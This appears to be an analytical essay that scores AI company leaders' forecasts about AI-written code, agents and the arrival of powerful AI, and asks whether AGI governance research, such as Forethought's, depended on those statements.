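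The forecast did much worse for the software industry as a whole. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are so far below the forecast that a moderate error in them wouldn't make the forecast right.

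Progress continued after the deadline. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming product Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. That was 14 months after the forecast, and the company still did not claim 90%.

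Greenblatt had expected the 90% mark to take 9 to 15 months, so he may also have been slightly too optimistic, but he still did better than Amodei. He reads Amodei's forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. He guesses that he would have earned a little over one "bit" of credit relative to Amodei, meaning that he gave a miss somewhat more than twice that probability, or over 70%. But he never published such a number beforehand, so the comparison relies partly on his own later assessment of his forecast.

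The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how useful AI is. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive as they would be without AI, partly because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code.

### Agents and the research intern

Altman predicted that in 2025 AI agents might "join the workforce" and make a real difference to what companies produce. By the end of the year, agents could finish substantial programming projects, though for most of the year they couldn't reliably book a flight. Their effect on output is harder to judge. Anthropic employees said in autumn 2025 that Claude was speeding them up by 20% to 40%, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. If a company full of AI experts gained only that much, ordinary companies probably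 gained little. Because Altman said only "might", his prediction can't be strictly judged right or wrong, but he seems to have been right about the agents and too early about their effect on output.

His June 2025 forecast that systems with "novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026 looks better. In October 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, cited rapid gains on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and argued that AI was becoming able to contribute to research. Clark is not a neutral judge, and there is no agreed definition of a novel insight.

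On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had met one target on time by building the automated research intern it had planned for that month. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, and no outsider has confirmed it. More than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human help, Help Net Security noted, so the system is some way from doing research by itself.

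### Did powerful AI arrive in "2026 or 2027"?

Anthropic officially forecast that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had made a similar prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" (quoted in Lockwood). This prediction was much firmer than the one in his essay three months earlier.

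Greenblatt tried to make the company's forecast testable. He counts it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't do any of three things: run AI research with essentially no human help, do the remote work of most scientific laboratories, or do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. In late 2025 he gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

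He also worked backwards to find what should happen in 2026 if Anthropic was right. By September, AI should make research engineers about five times as productive and usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. By December, it should be able to do all the research engineering. In September, OpenAI reported a system that handles research tasks of a few days under human direction, which suggests that the industry was well behind this schedule. The gap between days and months is large, although the two kinds of task are not identical and Anthropic may have been ahead of OpenAI.

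AI also improved faster than the trend Greenblatt used to argue against Anthropic's forecast, though apparently not fast enough to meet the company's date. He extended METR's earlier measurements and expected AI to complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. The best models had reached that range by May.

Amodei has moved towards later dates without quite withdrawing the old one. At Davos in January 2026, he was asked whether he stood by "26, 27" and said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off". He said it could easily take a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer. In June he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The middle of that range was about 18 months away, whereas Anthropic's forecast in March 2025 had been about 22 months away, so the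 wait had shrunk by about four months in fifteen.

Two statements from Anthropic in October 2026 gave different impressions. Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "The singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He meant that AI had begun to speed up science. Anthropic's prospectus, filed that month, described powerful AI as still to come. The prospectus deserves more trust, because a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus and seldom is over a lecture. Greenblatt similarly says he believes precise claims in Anthropic's technical reports but not Amodei's offhand remarks.

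Reporters have sometimes made Amodei's newer forecasts sound firmer than they were. At Davos he said that AI "might be six to 12 months away" from doing most, perhaps all, of a software engineer's work. Fortune (2026) described this as a prediction that AI would replace software engineers' work within a year. The 12 months end in January 2027.

The table shows where each forecast stood in early December 2026.

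| Forecast | Due | Result | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023: AI could talk like an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | Arguably true, but too vague to score | Nobody |
| Altman, January 2025: agents might join the workforce and change output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; their effect on output was probably small | Nobody formally |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not yet due | Nobody yet |
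| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Greenblatt, for Anthropic; Claude, for the industry |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | "May" prevents a score; over 80% at Anthropic in May | Anthropic supplied the figure |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Still ahead in October 2026 | Greenblatt wrote a test for July 2027 |
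| OpenAI, October 2025: automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Window still open | Nobody yet |

Amodei's 90% forecast is the only one that gave a number, has passed its deadline and was judged by someone outside the company, and it failed. One case can't show how unreliable leaders' forecasts are in general, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Greenblatt put the middle of Amodei's forecast at four and a half months and expected the real wait to be 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long. If Amodei's January 2025 forecast of "two or three years" is wrong by the same factor, AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks would arrive between 2029 and 2034.

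## Would the research have returned without the leaders' statements?

Governance researchers would probably have returned to studying the intelligence explosion even if Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had given no dates in late 2024 and early 2025. Forethought already existed by then, researchers who explain their change of mind mostly cite the models themselves, and the work continued when forecasts for AGI moved later. The effect of company heads' statements in 2023 is harder to judge, because those statements came within months of the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

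Three kinds of evidence are better than citations for answering this question: the order of events, what researchers say persuaded them, and what they did when forecasts put AGI later. Citations can't settle it because researchers don't always cite what persuaded them.

### What came first

Forethought's founders started in mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1 and about half a year before Altman wrote that he knew how to build AGI, so neither event can have prompted them. Forethought used an older organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, to get its operations going. MacAskill had been involved in that organisation too.

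o3's scores and the January forecasts may well have widened the audience for the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came out soon after them, in March 2025. According to Forethought, MacAskill's interview about the subject became the 80,000 Hours podcast's most popular episode up to then. It might have had fewer listeners a year earlier.

Some of the leaders' statements did come early enough to have influenced the founders. In May 2023 all three company heads signed the statement on extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-108* (2023) records Amodei's testimony that July. In the extracts in *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he divides the risks into three categories, starting with those people already faced. A month later he made the first of his "two or three years" forecasts. Any of these statements could have encouraged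 a philosopher choosing what to work on next, but so could using GPT-4.

Proposals for governing AGI internationally had also appeared before Forethought began. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis published in 2023, and one for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others published in 2024. So some people were working on AGI while most of the field dealt with current models. But these proposals also came after company heads had begun to warn of extinction, so they don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

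People in the circles that later produced much of the revival were already changing their minds about when transformative AI would arrive before executives' forecasts became regular news. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022, before ChatGPT, she wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her timelines had become considerably shorter, and that very short timelines had become much more common on the online forum LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community.

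### What people say changed their minds

Helen Toner helped found a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023. On 17 September 2024, five days after OpenAI released o1, she told a Senate subcommittee that people in policy circles often dismissed AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers took it entirely seriously (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). She said many of them thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

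She also quoted Amodei and Altman, but on the dangers of AI rather than on when AGI would arrive. Amodei had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and Altman had said the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

Toner's evidence came from the companies, but mostly from their staff rather than their leaders. An engineer talking to a board member has less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive talking to investors. Toner also cited more than ten years of steady progress and the billions of dollars going into the work. But she warned that without independent audits, lawmakers had to rely on what companies said about themselves. The same problem applied to part of her own testimony, because the senators could hardly check what OpenAI's engineers believed except by asking people like her.

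By April 2025, Toner was basing her argument on sceptics' forecasts instead. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) recalled that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline could mean human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A 2016 post had taken 8,500 words to argue that the chance of it arriving by 2036 was more than 10%. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates 3 to 20 years away. Company heads gave the shortest timelines, but even the longest would justify preparing, because treaties and safety research can take decades.

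A commenter on the forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* objected that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon take their jobs. They laughed and replied "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may not have known the latest models, as the commenter admitted, but AI enthusiasts may not know much physics. If opinion changed mainly within one social circle, its members' agreement may partly reflect how often they talk to each other.

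In March 2025, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that one reason he was focusing on AGI now was "just the crazy advances and progress we've seen in AI", and that he had really changed his view on timelines. He brought up the companies because of their stated aim of building AI as good as humans, and said he could find no account of how people would then live alongside trillions of AI beings. That gap is a reason to do governance research even for someone who ignores executives' predicted dates.

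80,000 Hours gave similar reasons for its change of strategy. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it based its view of timelines on the growing inputs to AI development and the speed of recent progress. It also mentioned the limited time before laws and norms became fixed, and many of its staff had already considered AI their most important priority. It cited no company head for any of this, but it knew about the leaders' forecasts because it had covered them in its own review.

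Wiblin begins his account of early 2025 with o1 and o3, which he says seemed to have a big impact both inside and outside the companies. He cites the January remarks by Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as examples of that impact. If he is right, Altman's confidence and the researchers' excitement had the same cause, and would have risen together even if nobody had read Altman's blog. Wiblin also thinks the huge coverage of *AI 2027* shifted the mood.

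Donors' reasons are harder to find, because most gave privately. One exception is Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had a budget to distribute through the funding site Manifund and asked Forethought to apply. In his comment on Forethought's funding page, he assumed that transformative AI was plausible in the near future and did not explain why. He had not read much of the group's work and relied on people he respected, including grantmakers. He also noted that important people at Anthropic and DeepMind thought highly of the work.

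| Who | Reasons given | Main type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, September 2024 | Beliefs of company staff, long-run progress, investment | Insiders' opinions and trends |
| Toner, April 2025 | Leaders and sceptics both within 3 to 20 years | Leader statements and independent forecasts |
| MacAskill, March 2025 | Rapid AI progress, companies' aim of building AGI | Model results |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Inputs to AI, speed of progress, laws not yet fixed | Trends and model results |
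| Wiblin, January 2026 | o1 and o3, coverage of *AI 2027* | Model results |
| Nanda, late 2025 | AI may be transformative soon, trusted people's opinions | Other people's judgement |

None of the researchers names an executive's predicted date for AGI as the main reason. This is some evidence that the research would have returned without the leaders' statements, but people are often wrong about why they believe things, and a philosopher may find it less embarrassing to cite model results than to cite Sam Altman. Model results also include a good deal of company publicity, such as most of o3's first scores.

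The people giving these accounts also have close ties to one another. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin works, and Wiblin interviewed him. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same answers from people who didn't know each other.

### What happened when forecasts lengthened

During 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033, and Altman lost interest in the term AGI. If the leaders' confidence had been sustaining the research, then papers, jobs and donations should have declined afterwards.

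Hiring didn't stop when people became more bearish about AI. Forethought advertised for research fellows in October 2025, the month that Wiblin later chose to illustrate that change in mood. It expected to hire at least three, according to its *2025 Fundraiser*. Its budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million and 16 staff if donors gave more.

Its finances had improved as well. By the time of the fundraiser, it had enough money to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026, about nine months beyond the date it gave at its launch. It wanted another $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027. But the $5.2 million it had raised over the previous twelve months isn't broken down by date. Donors may have given most of it in the first half of 2025, when excitement was high, in which case the total is weak evidence of how they behaved afterwards.

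The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, had more trouble raising money. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 had a $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds. Then in January one donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, more than the 350 had given together. The initial shortfall might reflect less public support or just an ambitious target. More than half of the donors were new, which doesn't suggest that the public had lost interest.

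The publication record can also mislead. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists five pieces on 3 August 2025, none for the next five months, eight in January 2026 and six more by the end of June. MacAskill presumably spent the autumn writing the pieces published in January, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a slump in his work, although it would look like one on a chart and would match the mood at the time.

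Five of the January pieces came out on the 26th and dealt with how countries might jointly build or govern AGI. MacAskill shared Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as work in progress, and noted that he did not plan to pursue that line of research further. He did not connect this decision with timelines.

Another of the five proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, a forum version from February, sets out the steps:

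1. Governments agree beforehand on a threshold that marks the start of the explosion, using technical benchmarks.
2. A panel of experts confirms when AI has crossed it.
3. The United States then pauses frontier AI development for one month.
4. During that month it convenes an international convention to decide how to handle what follows.

The threshold has to come before the most dangerous systems exist, but late enough for AI to help the delegates deliberate. Because an event triggers the plan, it would work in much the same way in 2028 or 2040, and a Metaculus forecast that moves two years later does not weaken it. The plan's weak point is the pause, because a government that had just crossed the threshold ahead of its rivals would have a strong motive to break its promise.

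Some researchers also relied less on short timelines as the predicted dates moved. In January 2026, MacAskill and Mia Taylor published "Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage". Toby Ord's Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, contrasts Amodei's view that a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030 with Ege Erdil's median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues for plans that make sense across a wide range of dates.

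A reply to the forum version of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still focus on early timelines, because fewer people are working on them, a world that has changed less is easier to plan for, and a fast transition is probably more dangerous.

After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" in its announcement to "within the next decade" but kept its strategy. It explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%. It had warned from the start that it would need a good reason to change course.

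This could mean that the work never depended much on AGI coming by 2030, or that people with budgets and careers in the subject found new reasons to continue. The events of 2025 fit either explanation, partly because the money and staff were already committed, and a research group with a year's funding wouldn't close because a forecast changed in August.

The change was also small and brief. In March 2025 Forethought's founders had estimated that AI research would most likely be mostly automated in two to eight years, so a delay of about two and a half years still left AGI within the period they were planning for. The company heads hadn't retreated much from their predictions either. OpenAI set its target for an automated AI researcher that October. By December, programmers were enthusiastic again about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin also points out that progress on Epoch AI's capabilities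 index was at least as fast in late 2025 as it had ever been, so a researcher who followed the measurements had little reason to stop.

A commenter on Forethought's funding page asked which findings would convince the group that a major part of its agenda was wrong. Without an answer, it is difficult to know how bad the news would have to be before output fell. To test whether the research depends on the leaders' statements, company heads would have to predict AGI around 2050 for several years, long enough for grants and contracts to run out. The events of 2025 show only that the research did not rise and fall with the leaders' latest remarks.

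### How a statement can matter without a citation

Leaders may have made AGI a respectable subject for officials. Toner testified at a hearing titled "Insiders' Perspectives", where the other witnesses included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders began by explaining that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). An opinion piece in TIME then used Toner's testimony to argue that AGI was no longer a distant speculation. An official who read the piece and commissioned a report on AGI would have been influenced by what people inside AI companies believed, but might cite only TIME and Toner, a Georgetown researcher.

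The executives' statements seem to have been less effective, because Toner complained that people in Washington took talk of AGI for marketing. People who had left the companies were probably easier to believe. Still, Forethought now says that people in the US government, at regulators and in senior positions at AI companies are interested in its ideas and can act on them. Years of public warnings from Altman and Amodei presumably helped create this audience, which makes the research more worthwhile.

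The leaders' statements may also have influenced the research through donors. Forethought didn't name its first two donors, both wealthy individuals, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded them. Nanda's comment suggests a less direct connection. He mentioned that a lot of money might come from Anthropic employees in future, and their shares are worth more if investors believe that powerful AI is near. A forecast could therefore increase funding for governance research even if no researcher believed it. Future donations can't explain why the work began in 2024, but they could affect how large the field becomes.

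Beliefs about AGI also spread when staff change jobs. Aschenbrenner, Brundage and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI before they wrote independently about AGI. Joe Carlsmith, who has recommended Forethought to donors, moved in the opposite direction, from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. What these people learn from colleagues is probably more detailed than a chief executive's blog posts. If Altman had never given a public date, Kokotajlo would still have known what OpenAI was trying to do. The leaders' silence would not have stopped beliefs from spreading this way unless their staff had also kept quiet.

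Governance researchers also influence the companies. Forethought has advised some of them on their model specifications, which set out how an AI system should behave, and plans more work with them on safeguards against coups. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on the funding page that the group had been among the biggest influences on his research. So when an executive and a governance researcher make the same point in the same year, either may have got it from the other.

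### The same books

The leaders and the researchers may also both have got their ideas about AGI from Bostrom. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his February 2015 post on the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence. In 2023 he wrote on X that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and was writing about intelligence explosions long before most academics. Forethought names Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano as the people whose early work led to much of today's effort to reduce AI risk. Christiano later spent several years at OpenAI.

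This shared reading explains why company heads and governance researchers often sound alike. Altman's "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and MacAskill and Moorhouse's software feedback loop both come from Good's idea of a machine that designs a better machine, so neither side needed to get the idea from the other.

But the books can't explain the timing. Researchers had read *Superintelligence* years before 2023, when many of them were busy with training thresholds and model tests. Between then and the revival, mainly the models changed. Leaders and researchers who had read the same books may have reacted separately to that change. The leaders' statements may also have sped up the researchers' return a little, but it is hard to tell from the outside how much difference they made.
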